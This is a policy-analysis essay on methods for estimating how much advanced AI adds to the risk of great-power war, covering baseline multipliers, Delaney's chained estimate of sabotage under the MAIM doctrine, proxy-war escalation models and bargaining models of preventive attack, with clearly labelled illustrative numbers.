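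An analyst can avoid counting AI twice by dividing the hazard rate that already includes AI by AI's multiplier. The hazard rate with AI is 1.35% a year. If AI multiplies the rate by 1.5, which is an assumption and not an estimate, the rate without AI is 1.35% / 1.5, or 0.9% a year. That gives an 8.6% chance of war over ten years, compared with 12.6% with AI, so AI contributes 4 points. An analyst who multiplied 1.35% by 1.5 instead would report a total risk of about 18% over ten years and a contribution of nearly 6 points.

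The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed multipliers.

| Assumed multiplier | Yearly rate without AI | Ten-year probability without AI | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.69% | 15.5% | −2.9 points |
| 1 | 1.35% | 12.6% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.90% | 8.6% | +4.0 points |
| 3 | 0.45% | 4.4% | +8.2 points |

The probability of war with AI is 12.6% in every row. A larger multiplier only lowers the estimated probability of war without AI, so AI's contribution cannot exceed 12.6 percentage points on this baseline, however large the multiplier is.

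One check on a multiplier is whether the no-AI rate it implies is believable. A multiplier of 1.5 implies a no-AI rate of 0.9% a year, about the same as Clare's adjusted historical frequency, which makes no separate allowance for AI. This match shows that 1.5 is compatible with Clare's figures, but not that they support it, because the historical figure counts mostly larger wars, and the increase from 0.9% to 1.35% also reflects tension over Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and any other factors Clare had in mind.

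A baseline that excluded AI from the start would be better, but analysts who set AI aside tend to exclude only some of its effects. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* identifies the century's likely great powers on the assumption that no breakthrough technology transforms economic growth. That assumption excludes an AI boom that would change which countries are great powers, but it still allows for AI weapons and a government's fear of a rival's AI.

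Dividing the work between teams can cause the opposite error. In the comments on *How bad could a war get*, a participant explained that they had been asking how much existential risk from conflict remained after excluding AI, biological and nuclear weapons, which have separate profiles. They admitted that readers could not have known this, and then noticed that the AI profile said little about AI as a weapon. If war researchers and AI researchers each leave the overlap to the other, neither total includes the risk of a war caused by AI.

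### Where multipliers come from

Explicit multipliers for AI's effect on the risk of great-power war are hard to find, and so are paired estimates of the risk with and without AI. The tenfold rise or fall in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* is one of the few explicit numbers, and it is meant to illustrate an argument. Other writers usually judge only the direction of the effect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an uncontrolled AI arms race between nuclear states would raise the probability of a nuclear first strike if the race became military, but does not estimate by how much. Kempkey and colleagues define a multiplier on the risk of great-power war, but it measures the effect of smaller wars rather than AI, and they too judge only its direction.

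Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* treats great-power war as a risk factor for existential catastrophe, so it addresses how much war adds to the risk of catastrophe. The 80,000 Hours estimate that war has a 0.05% to 2% chance of seriously damaging the long-term future this century also concerns the consequences of war. Neither can supply the missing multiplier, which is how much AI adds to the risk of war.

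Political scientists can estimate multipliers for some other influences on war. Bruce Russett and John Oneal compared pairs of countries that depended on each other's trade to different degrees. They reported that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of dependence lowered the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%, a multiplier of about 0.68. That number is open to doubt because countries that trade heavily also tend to be richer, more democratic and members of the same international organisations, and these influences are difficult to separate. AGI's multiplier can't be estimated this way because there are no pairs of countries to compare.

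An analyst could instead ask forecasters for the probability of war by 2040 if AGI arrives before 2035 and if it does not, then convert both answers to hazard rates and divide the first by the second. The ratio would measure the association between AGI and war, which may differ from AGI's effect on the risk of war. In a world that reaches AGI early, the great powers may already have been spending heavily to outdo one another, and that rivalry would account for some of the extra risk. To isolate AGI's effect, the forecasters would have to assume the same level of rivalry in both cases, and the analyst could not easily check whether they had.

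In practice, the analyst weighs the mechanisms and picks a number. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single value, provided the analyst carries the whole range through the calculation.

### When the direction is in doubt

Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effect of AGI and ASI on international relations is very hard to predict. This uncertainty does not justify a multiplier of 1, because a large rise in risk can outweigh an equally likely fall, as in the tenfold example from *AI takeoff and nuclear war*.

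Suppose, again for illustration, that AI is equally likely to halve or triple the no-AI rate of 0.9% a year. The ten-year probability of war is 4.4% if the rate halves and 23.7% if it triples. The average is 14%, compared with 8.6% without AI, so AI adds more than 5 percentage points to the expected risk.

If the two equally likely multipliers were 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the average would be 8.5%, slightly below the 8.6% without AI. The sizes of the possible effects matter as much as their probabilities, but analysts often discuss at length whether AI would raise or lower the risk and hardly discuss by how much.

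The analyst should convert each multiplier to a probability before taking the average. Averaging 0.5 and 3 first gives a multiplier of 1.75 and a ten-year probability of 14.6%, which is slightly too high. Over 30 years, it gives 38% instead of the correct 34%. This happens because, as in Clare's mixture of constant risk and durable peace, the average rate declines as years pass without a war, even though neither possible rate changes. After ten years without a war, the chance that the true multiplier is 3 falls from 50% to about 44%.

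### Multipliers that change over time

A constant multiplier assumes that AI affects the risk as much next year as it will in 2050, which hardly anyone believes. An analyst can instead let the multiplier vary from year to year. Suppose AI has no effect for five years and then doubles the baseline rate of 0.9% a year. The ten-year probability is 12.6%, the same as with a constant multiplier of 1.5, but the 20-year probability is 27%, compared with 23.7% for the constant multiplier.

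Each extra multiplier requires another judgement, and a separate number for each of 30 years would imply a precision that nobody has. Two or three periods are probably enough unless the analyst has reason to expect a short spike in risk, for example as AGI approaches.

Multiplying a baseline risk also assumes that AI's effect grows in proportion to the existing danger. This is plausible if AI mostly worsens existing disputes, for example by shortening the time for decisions in a crisis over Taiwan. It is less plausible if AI creates a new cause of war, because two countries with no other serious quarrel might fight over a project to build ASI. To model that possibility, an analyst would add a fixed amount to the hazard rate. On a baseline of 0.9%, multiplying by 1.5 and adding 0.45 points give the same answer. On a baseline of 0.2%, the same multiplier adds only 0.1 points. An analyst who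 takes a multiplier from a study of one pair of countries and applies it to another is assuming proportionality, often without noticing.

### One number for every mechanism

A single multiplier hides the reasoning behind it. A value of 1.5 could come from weighing better intelligence against faster weapons, or from a vague feeling that AI is dangerous, and the calculation would look the same. Nobody can test the multiplier either, because ten years without a great-power war would be compatible with every value in the table above.

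Defenders of the method can reply that more elaborate models contain just as much judgement, spread over more inputs. If a model has eight guessed inputs, a reader has to examine all eight to find out what drives the answer, though the model may look more rigorous than one with a single guess. With a multiplier, disagreement is easy to locate. If two analysts accept an annual no-AI rate of 0.9% but their multipliers, both near 1.5, differ by 0.1, their estimates of the ten-year risk will differ by about 0.8 percentage points.

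The reply is right about transparency, which makes a multiplier a useful check on estimates reached in other ways. Any pair of probabilities with and without AI implies a multiplier, so an analyst whose detailed model implies a factor of 20 may want to re-examine the model. But the multiplier is still a guess, and it is of little help to a government that wants to lower the risk. A multiplier of 1.5 could reflect faulty warning systems or fear of a rival's AGI, which require very different remedies.

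## Chaining conditional steps

A chained decomposition replaces the single multiplier with a sequence of events that would end in war, each with its own probability. A government can then look through the events for one it could prevent.

### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(B | A) is the chance of B when A has happened. The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, as long as each probability is conditional on every earlier step.

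Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures (all figures here are invented). In 50 of them, China comes to fear that American ASI would leave it powerless, and in 20 of those 50 it attacks American data centres. It never attacks in the other 50. The chance of an attack if China is afraid is 20 in 50, or 40%, and multiplying that by the 50% chance that China is afraid gives the correct answer of 20%. An analyst who asks only "How likely is China to attack American data centres?" gets 20%, the share of all 100 futures that include an attack. Multiplying that by 50% gives 10%, which is too low because the 20% already accounts for the chance that China is unafraid.

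### The sabotage claim

The best-known chain about AI and the great powers began as an argument without numbers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

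Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's ASI project threatens a state's survival because its developers could either lose control of the system, endangering everyone, or keep control and have other countries at their mercy. They also argue that AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. A rival could bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Moving the machines underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and saboteurs could strike before the work was finished. A state should therefore expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers and could produce a stalemate, much as nuclear weapons did.

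They also draw a tree of what might follow if the United States launched a crash programme to build ASI. It branches on whether China sabotages the programme, which country pulls ahead, whether the leader keeps control once AI systems conduct AI research by themselves, and whether that research yields a superweapon. The branches end in one side's defeat, human extinction or escalation. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome but assigns no probabilities to the branches, so the tree shows possible routes to war without estimating how likely war is.

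In December 2025, Oscar Delaney of IAPS reduced the argument to three steps and gave his own probability for each. He assumed that the United States is ahead and that each country acts as a single decision-maker.

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops ASI: about 70%.
2. Given that expectation, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months: about 60%.
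3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

### Reasons for and against each step

Delaney thinks China would have reason to expect to be disempowered, because AI that improves itself could turn a small American lead into a large one, which the United States might use to hold back Chinese AI. Artificial superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China. If the change took months or years, Chinese intelligence would probably notice in time, since American developers guard their secrets poorly.

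Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. China can keep its launch systems off any network, and even an ingenious attack, such as tiny drones jamming missile launchers with small explosions, could leave China with dozens of warheads to retaliate with. Chinese leaders may also doubt that ASI is coming, and spies who can report what an American laboratory is doing may not foresee what its work will lead to.

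*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a separate critique by Wildeford and Delaney, adds that China was then only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability once AI automates AI research. This supports the 70% figure only to the extent that such rapid acceleration is likely and Beijing expects it.

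China's motive for attacking would be that of any declining state that cannot trust a rising rival's promises. Delaney considers making an American promise credible by writing into the AI's rules that it must never help overthrow a foreign government, but he suspects that the US government would not accept so strict a limit. China's options range from cyberattacks on training runs, through hired saboteurs and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones before it.

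Fear of retaliation could stop China from using any of them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A conventional missile strike would be even riskier, because the United States might be unable to tell that the incoming missiles carried no nuclear warheads. China might also never find a clear moment to act if the United States added computing power gradually.

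Critics emphasize this missing red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the sabotage proposal in its present form falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research could serve as the line, and that vague threats also deter. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although Washington has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, because a rival at peace with the United States has little to gain from taking down its grid, whereas China would have a great deal to gain from stopping ASI if it expected to be disempowered.

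The United States might back down because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A settlement that left both countries strong would meet most American aims, and China could make it easier to accept by slowing its own AI too. But hawks could present any concession as surrender. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, since it has failed to act on so many of its "final warnings", or they might keep developing AI in hardened or scattered data centres. Delaney replies that hardening or scattering data centres would take a lot of time and money, and that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually.

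Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. A country that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that sabotage and the cost of guarding against it would still slow a determined state, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and could justify sterner measures. Their reply gives a reason to expect delay but does little to show that the United States would back down, and sterner measures against a government that has refused to back down might start a war.

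### From a forced slowdown to a war

Delaney describes his 25% as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months. But his definition of a Chinese attack already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay on his figures is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China forces a slowdown and the United States then accepts it, so it is not a probability of war and, if anything, measures how often the crisis ends without one.

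His three figures divide the possible futures into four groups.

| Outcome, if the United States bids for ASI | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not attack or fails to cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

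War is most likely in the last group, but the United States could refuse to back down without fighting. It might absorb the damage and rebuild, or retaliate only in cyberspace. A war estimate therefore also needs the probability that refusal leads to direct armed conflict. Delaney does not give one, so the rest of this calculation combines his figures with assumed values. If that probability is 10%, the probability of war is 0.168 × 0.1, or 1.7%. If it is 50%, the probability of war is 8.4%.

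Whether 10% or 50% is more plausible depends on how China attacked. If hackers had deleted code and ruined a training run, even 10% might be too high. If missiles had hit data centres in Virginia, the armed forces of two great powers would already be in direct conflict, and 50% would be too low. A better chain would split the attack into covert and open versions and give each its own chance of leading to war.

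Both results also assume that the United States makes a bid for ASI. If the chance of a bid within the period were 50%, again an invented figure, the range would fall to 0.8–4.2%.

The other groups also carry some risk of war. A Chinese attack could provoke a violent response even if it failed to cause six months' delay, and the United States could retaliate before backing down. Suppose the chance of war is 2% where China does not attack effectively and 5% where the United States eventually backs down. This would add 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points to the total risk, more than doubling the low estimate of 1.7% but raising the high one by a much smaller proportion.

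Comparing this result with the baseline method gives a rough check. The 0.9% yearly rate used earlier for a world without AI gives an 8.6% chance of war over ten years. If the American bid comes within those ten years and the sabotage route is independent of all others, adding a 1.7% to 8.4% chance of war through sabotage has the same effect as multiplying the yearly rate by about 1.2 to 2. Multipliers of that size are unremarkable, which is mildly reassuring about the arithmetic but does not show that the steps are right.

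### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

A great-power war over AI need not begin with a data centre. In August 2026 Kempkey and colleagues published two chains that begin with smaller conflicts, including civil wars and proxy wars, in which outside powers back opposing sides. Their Model A follows one such conflict as it grows:

P(great-power war | smaller conflict) = rate of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join opposing sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

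The left-hand side of this equation assumes that a smaller conflict has already broken out, so the rate at which such conflicts break out should not appear on the right. The appendix defines that rate as a baseline frequency, which can be greater than one. The product is the chance that a given conflict becomes a great-power war if the rate is left out, and approximately a yearly hazard rate if it is included. Suppose that two relevant conflicts begin each year, great powers join opposing sides in 20% of them, 5% of those come to the brink of direct fighting, and de-escalation fails in 20% of the cases at the brink. The chance of a great-power war is then 0.2% per conflict and 0.4% per year. Anyone who puts numbers into Model A has to decide which of these to estimate.

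AI could change every term after the rate. It may make intervention cheaper and easier to deny, since a patron can send autonomous drones instead of advisers. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's ship by mistake, and faster decisions leave less time to restrain an ally. Fabricated videos could then make it harder for governments to trust what they are told, though AI may also improve early warning. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with Manila.

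Historical data constrain the values only loosely. Studies cited in the appendix find that allies join a war 23% to 30% of the time when they count all treaty obligations, but about 75% of the time when they count specific military commitments. The choice between those studies alone could change the result by a factor of three. The appendix also cites Paul Huth's finding that great powers failed to deter an attack on an ally in 41.4% of 58 cases. But an attack on an ally is not yet a war between great powers, so 41.4% is probably far too high an estimate of the chance of escalation.

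Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy conflicts during the Cold War, none of which became a direct great-power war. They attribute this to successful crisis management rather than low danger, citing frequent false alarms in American warning systems among other evidence. Model A cannot be used to test this explanation, because a high chance of escalation with excellent de-escalation can give the same product as a low chance of escalation with mediocre de-escalation. The difference matters if AI weakens crisis management, because this would greatly raise the risk of war only if the chance of escalation is high. The count is also zero only if Korea is treated as a near miss rather than a great-power war.

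Model B leaves individual conflicts aside and treats smaller wars as a source of general instability:

P(great-power war | smaller conflicts) = instability multiplier × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

AI could raise the multiplier through politics, such as when disinformation from a proxy war destroys trust between the patrons. It could also do so through military technology. Ukraine's Avengers system, which uses machine vision to scan drone footage, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and other armed forces may hurry to match such results. To isolate AI's contribution, an analyst would need one multiplier with AI and another without it. Kempkey and colleagues provide no such pair, but invented inputs can illustrate the calculation. If the multipliers were 1.3 with AI and 1.1 without it, and a great-power crisis occurred every two years with a 1% chance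 of leading to war, AI would raise the yearly risk from 0.55% to 0.65%.

The crisis rate has a problem similar to the one that affected the baselines. It is supposed to exclude the effects of smaller wars, but the database the appendix cites for it covers crises from 1918 to 2021, when there were many such wars. Multiplying that historical rate by an instability factor would count some of the same risk twice.

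Kempkey and colleagues judge the terms in words, using a yardstick from British intelligence that ties phrases such as "likely" to ranges of probability. They apply these phrases only to the direction of a change, so a "likely" rise in the escalation rate could be from 5% to 5.1% or from 5% to 50%. They acknowledge that the yardstick suits discrete events better than shifts in a rate.

They find that an increase in smaller wars would probably raise the chance of great-power war as AI advances, though perhaps only slightly. They are nearly certain that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but leave open whether that makes great powers more likely to fight, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders. This finding does not measure how much AI itself adds to the risk.

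### A tree that covers every branch

A full tree assigns a probability to every fork instead of following one path, as a chain does. An entry in a 2023 contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used a full tree for catastrophes caused by AGI, including those in which people stay in control of the system. The tree assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and that a catastrophe follows. It then splits on whether competition is intense, whether takeoff is fast, whether one AI system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For example, the path through intense competition, fast takeoff, one dominant system and misalignment has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 12.6%. The probabilities at each fork add up to 100%, so the probabilities of the 16 endings do too.

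The entry attributes 65% of AGI catastrophes to something other than loss of control. With a 26% chance of an AGI catastrophe, the chance of one not caused by loss of control is about 17%, including 6% for catastrophes from which humanity never recovers.

Neither figure is a probability of war, because the same category includes engineered pandemics, permanent totalitarian rule and the corruption of public debate, and the entry does not estimate war separately. It quotes an existing estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and adds that AGI would probably raise this considerably, but does not estimate by how much.

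The 26% may leave out many of the relevant wars. It comes from Metaculus forecasts of a 38% chance that the world's population falls by at least a tenth within some five-year period this century, and a 46% chance that, if this happens, an AI failure is the cause. Multiplying these and dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives roughly 26%. Forecasters could reasonably have classed a nuclear war that AI helped to start as a nuclear catastrophe rather than an AI failure. A great-power war that killed a few million people would not reach the one-tenth threshold.

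### Steps that depend on one another

Delaney treats his steps as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that among the futures in which China expects to be disempowered, the United States would back down in 60% and resist in 40%. Suppose also that China can predict the US response fairly well, and attacks effectively in 80% of the futures where the United States would back down and 30% of those where it would resist.

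The overall chance of an effective attack is still 60%, since 0.6 × 0.8 plus 0.4 × 0.3 equals 0.6. But an attack followed by American resistance now happens in only 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of these futures, because China's caution makes it less likely to attack when the United States would resist. Multiplying by the 70% chance that China expects disempowerment gives 8.4%, about half the 17% in the table.

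Dependence can also raise the joint probability. Suppose that relations are bitter in half of these futures, with a 90% chance of an effective attack and a 60% chance that America would resist. In the other half, the chances are 30% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 40%, but attack and resistance now tend to occur together, so their joint probability rises to 21% after multiplying by the 70%. These invented cases have the same average probability at every step, but the branch most likely to end in war is two and a half times as probable in one as in the other.

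Delaney's multiplication is still correct if his 60% is the probability that America backs down after it has just been attacked, as his wording requires. The error comes from estimating American resolve in general and then using that estimate as if it were conditional on an attack.

China may also misjudge American resolve, which would bring back some of the dangerous cases. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage can deter only if the important decision-makers already believe in the threat, and that there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word". A chain could include a separate step for the chance that China expects America to yield when it will not.

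The feedback also affects whether the United States makes the bid on which the whole chain depends. Delaney observes that a government that expected to be attacked and then to give way might do better not to race visibly. The bids that do occur would therefore tend to come from governments that expect China to hold back or that intend to resist if attacked. Among those governments, the chance of backing down could be well below 60%, and the risk of war correspondingly higher.

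Kempkey and colleagues face the same difficulty with shared causes. Faster military decisions raise the chance of escalation in Model A and the chance that a crisis becomes a war in Model B, so adding the two results could count the same risk twice. A proxy war that produces a great-power crisis also falls under both models. They list such overlaps but do not correct for them, and they acknowledge that treating the pathways separately could also miss cases where the pathways reinforce each other.

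### Paths outside the chain

A chain gives the probability of only its own path. Delaney's product omits a slowdown that China achieves by threats alone, because his definition requires an attack that causes delay. It also omits attacks by other countries. The United States could attack a Chinese project, and Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it saw no hope of disrupting its rival's AI or stealing its best models.

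Defenders of the sabotage strategy reply that most of these dangers come from the race to ASI and would exist without any doctrine of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports this view, finding that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an unrestrained race. Whether the danger comes from the race or from sabotage matters for judging sabotage as a policy, but it matters less for estimating AI's contribution to the risk of war. A world without advanced AI would have neither, so the estimate should include the risk from both.

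An analyst can deal with omissions by building more chains, but each one adds guesses and chances to count the same war twice. Reporting a single chain's result as the risk from one route to war is safer than presenting it as the total risk.

### Many steps and false precision

Long chains tend to produce low probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and people who judge steps one at a time rarely go as high as 90%, because some doubt always seems reasonable. Someone who wanted war to look unlikely could lower the estimate by dividing the scenario into more steps.

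Having many steps is harmless if each probability is properly conditional, because later steps should become more likely as earlier ones come true. For example, one listed reason to doubt that the United States would back down is that Chinese attacks might fail to hold back its AI. If the attacks have already delayed American AI by six months, they have worked at least for a time, and this reason loses much of its force. An analyst who still lowers the probability of backing down for that reason has counted the same doubt under two steps.

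Modest errors also compound. If each of Delaney's three probabilities could be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, the chance of a forced slowdown ranges from 15% to 39%, and the chance that America refuses to back down after an effective attack ranges from 9% to 28%. If the chance that this refusal leads to war is still between 10% and 50%, the overall chance of war ranges from 0.9% to 14%. The decimal place in a figure such as 8.4% is useful only for checking the arithmetic.

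People can disagree by far more than ten points. The contest entry mentions a 2022 report by Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI into a chain of steps. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the same steps reached answers that differed by a factor of roughly a million. Kempkey and colleagues avoid this problem by not giving numbers, so readers can't tell from their work whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

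The best argument for chains is that they make such disagreements easier to locate. If two analysts accept the 17% but put the final link at 10% and 50%, they know that they disagree about how a refusal turns into fighting, and they can look for evidence on how states have responded to sabotage. An analyst can also check for inconsistency by first estimating the chance of a war over ASI directly and then comparing that estimate with the chain's result. If the direct estimate is 10% and the chain gives 2%, the chain may be missing a path to war or using probabilities that are too low, or the direct estimate may rely too heavily on one vivid story.

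## Bargaining models of preventive attack

Delaney's 60% figure for a Chinese attack is a judgement about how Chinese leaders would behave. Researchers use bargaining models to work out when an attack would serve a state's interests. They compare what a declining state could expect from war now with the most it could get by keeping the peace, given that its rival will drive a harder bargain later. Fearon (1995) set out this comparison, and Powell (2006) generalised it, arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising state to compensate the declining one.

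### The condition for attack

Suppose two states divide a prize every year, such as influence over a region, and the whole prize is worth 1 a year. (Every number in this example is invented.) Each state values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now, a ratio economists call the discount factor. Holding the whole prize forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the states fight, the winner keeps the prize forever.

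The declining state has an even chance of winning today. War would cost it *k*, in the same units as the prize, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − *k*, or 5 − *k*.

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state is stronger and will offer only just enough to prevent a war. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to *q*, its position next year is worth 10*q* − *k*, or zero if that is negative, because a state can always give up the prize without fighting. Write *p* for its chance of winning today, δ for the discount factor and *V* for the value of holding the prize for ever. The declining state attacks if

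*pV* − *k* > 1 + δ × max(0, *qV* − *k*)

If the state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 45%, it never attacks, whatever the cost of war, *k*. When *k* is at most 4.5, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − *k*), or 5.05 − 0.9*k*, which is more than the 5 − *k* it would get from attacking now. When *k* is above 4.5, waiting is worth 1 and attacking now is worth less than 0.5.

Now suppose the chance will fall to 30%. If war costs less than 3, waiting is worth 3.7 − 0.9*k*, which is less than 5 − *k*, so the state attacks. If war costs 3 or more, the state can expect nothing from next year on, so waiting is worth only 1, and the state attacks if 5 − *k* is more than 1. The state therefore attacks whenever war costs it less than 4. An analyst who missed the change at 3 and used 3.7 − 0.9*k* throughout would get a threshold of 13, and would predict an attack even when war cost the state more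 than the whole prize was worth.

The rising state would give up more than 1 to avoid this war, since it expects to do very well from next year on. But it cannot hand over next year's prize today, so the commitment problem remains.

### Size, speed and nuclear costs

The table shows how the threshold changes with the expected fall in power, starting from an even chance of victory.

| Chance of winning from next year | The state attacks if war costs it less than |
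|---|---|
| 45% | Never attacks |
| 44% | 0.4 |
| 42% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 4 |
| 30% | 4 |
| 10% | 4 |

Nearly all the change happens between 44% and 40%. Below 40%, a worse future makes no difference, because a state for which war costs 4 already expects nothing from next year's bargain. An analyst using this model therefore needs to know only whether ASI would push the balance past this fairly narrow band, not exactly how powerful it would be. Within the band, an error of two percentage points could reverse the prediction.

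A slower shift in power can remove the danger of preventive attack. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 30% in four yearly steps of five points, it never attacks, whatever war costs, because the rising state can compensate it for each year's loss out of that year's prize. If the same fall happens in a single year, the declining state attacks whenever war costs less than 4. Takeoff speed therefore matters a great deal in these models, and so does the assumption that states bargain once a year.

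Nuclear weapons can remove the incentive to attack by raising *k*. A threshold of 4 is 40% of the value of holding the prize forever, and a nuclear war would cost far more than most prizes are worth. If a conventional war costs the attacker 1 and nuclear escalation would add 100, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of escalation is below 3%.

Attacking can become worthwhile again if leaders think much more is at stake. Costs are measured relative to the prize, so if the prize is the survival of the state and worth ten times as much, the cost of the same war falls to 0.1 and the added cost of nuclear escalation falls to 10. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of escalation is below 39%. Two advisers who agreed on every military fact could still disagree about attacking because one thought losing the AI race meant poorer trade terms and the other thought it meant the end of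 the regime.

The model also treats an attack as a war for the whole prize, whereas a strike on data centres would aim only to stop the shift in power. Suppose the two states now share the prize equally, and a strike has a probability *s* of keeping the balance even. If it fails, the attacker's chance of winning a later war falls to 30%. Leaving aside the losses from that later war, the attacker's position next year is worth 5 if the strike works and 3 if it fails. Striking is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (3 + 2*s*) − *k*, where *k* is the attacker's losses from the strike, including any retaliation. Waiting is worth at most 3.7. A strike that is certain to work is worthwhile if *k* is below 1.3. One with an even chance is worthwhile only if *k* is below 0.4, and one with less than a 28% chance is never worthwhile. A strike that only delayed the rival would be worth less still.

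### From a threshold to a probability

The inequality gives a yes-or-no answer for each set of inputs, so an analyst who wants a probability must treat the inputs as uncertain. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the cost of war as the declining state's leaders see it, and *k*\* is the threshold below which they attack, the probability of attack is *F*(*k*\*).

Suppose the analyst thinks the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 12. One-fifth of that range lies below 4, so the probability of attack is 20% if power shifts from 50% to 30%. The size of the shift is uncertain too. If there is a 60% chance that the declining state's odds fall only to 45%, a 10% chance that they fall to 42% and a 30% chance that they fall to 30%, the overall probability of attack is 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.2%. The whole 6.2% is AI's marginal contribution through this route if the odds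 would never have fallen below 45% without AI and the attack amounts to direct armed conflict rather than, say, a quiet cyberattack.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of the cost distribution lies just below the threshold. Raising the range of costs by 1.5, to between 3.5 and 13.5, cuts the estimate from 20% to 5%. Nobody can measure the cost of a war with China or the United States to within 1.5 of these units, so the algebra can make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

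### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash developed a qualitative framework for judging when AGI might tempt a state to start a preventive war. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, quotes its four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that the state expects
- how effective the available forms of preventive action would be
- what they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

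The first three correspond closely to terms in the inequality. The expected shift is the gap between *p* and *q*. Effectiveness is *p* in an all-out war, or *s* in a limited strike, and cost is *k*. Inevitability concerns the inequality's underlying assumption that a stronger rival will press its advantage as far as it can. A state that thinks its rival might leave it alone has more to gain by waiting.

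The framework also considers the size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power. The risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets AGI first. Clark infers that slow adoption would lower the risk, because a state that was behind would think it still had time to catch up.

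Burdette and Demelash applied the variables to three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They found that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", which can include strikes that do not lead to war.

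The state without AGI has more to fear, but it is also in a worse position to act. It would have to attack a rival that was already ahead, without knowing how close that rival was to AGI or whether damaging its data centres would stop it from getting there. It could instead try to steal the technology or catch up later. A state that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do, and may be able to use it to attack more effectively and limit retaliation.

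The inequality shows the same asymmetry. Take a state without AGI whose chance of winning a war is about to fall from 50% to 20% because its rival will soon have it. It attacks if war costs it less than 4. Now take a state with a monopoly on AGI whose chance is about to fall from 80% to 50% because its rival is catching up. Both lose 30 points, but the second attacks at any cost below 7, because a war today offers it 8 − *k* instead of 5 − *k*. If AGI also lowers the losses it expects, *k* is more likely to be below the threshold. (These figures are illustrations too.)

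The nuclear record fits part of this explanation. The United States considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and the Soviet Union considered one on China in 1969, but neither went ahead. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In each case the state that considered attacking had a nuclear lead, and the one that attacked had the least to fear from its target. Three cases can't establish a rule, and the American restraint also shows that a nuclear monopoly can end without a war.

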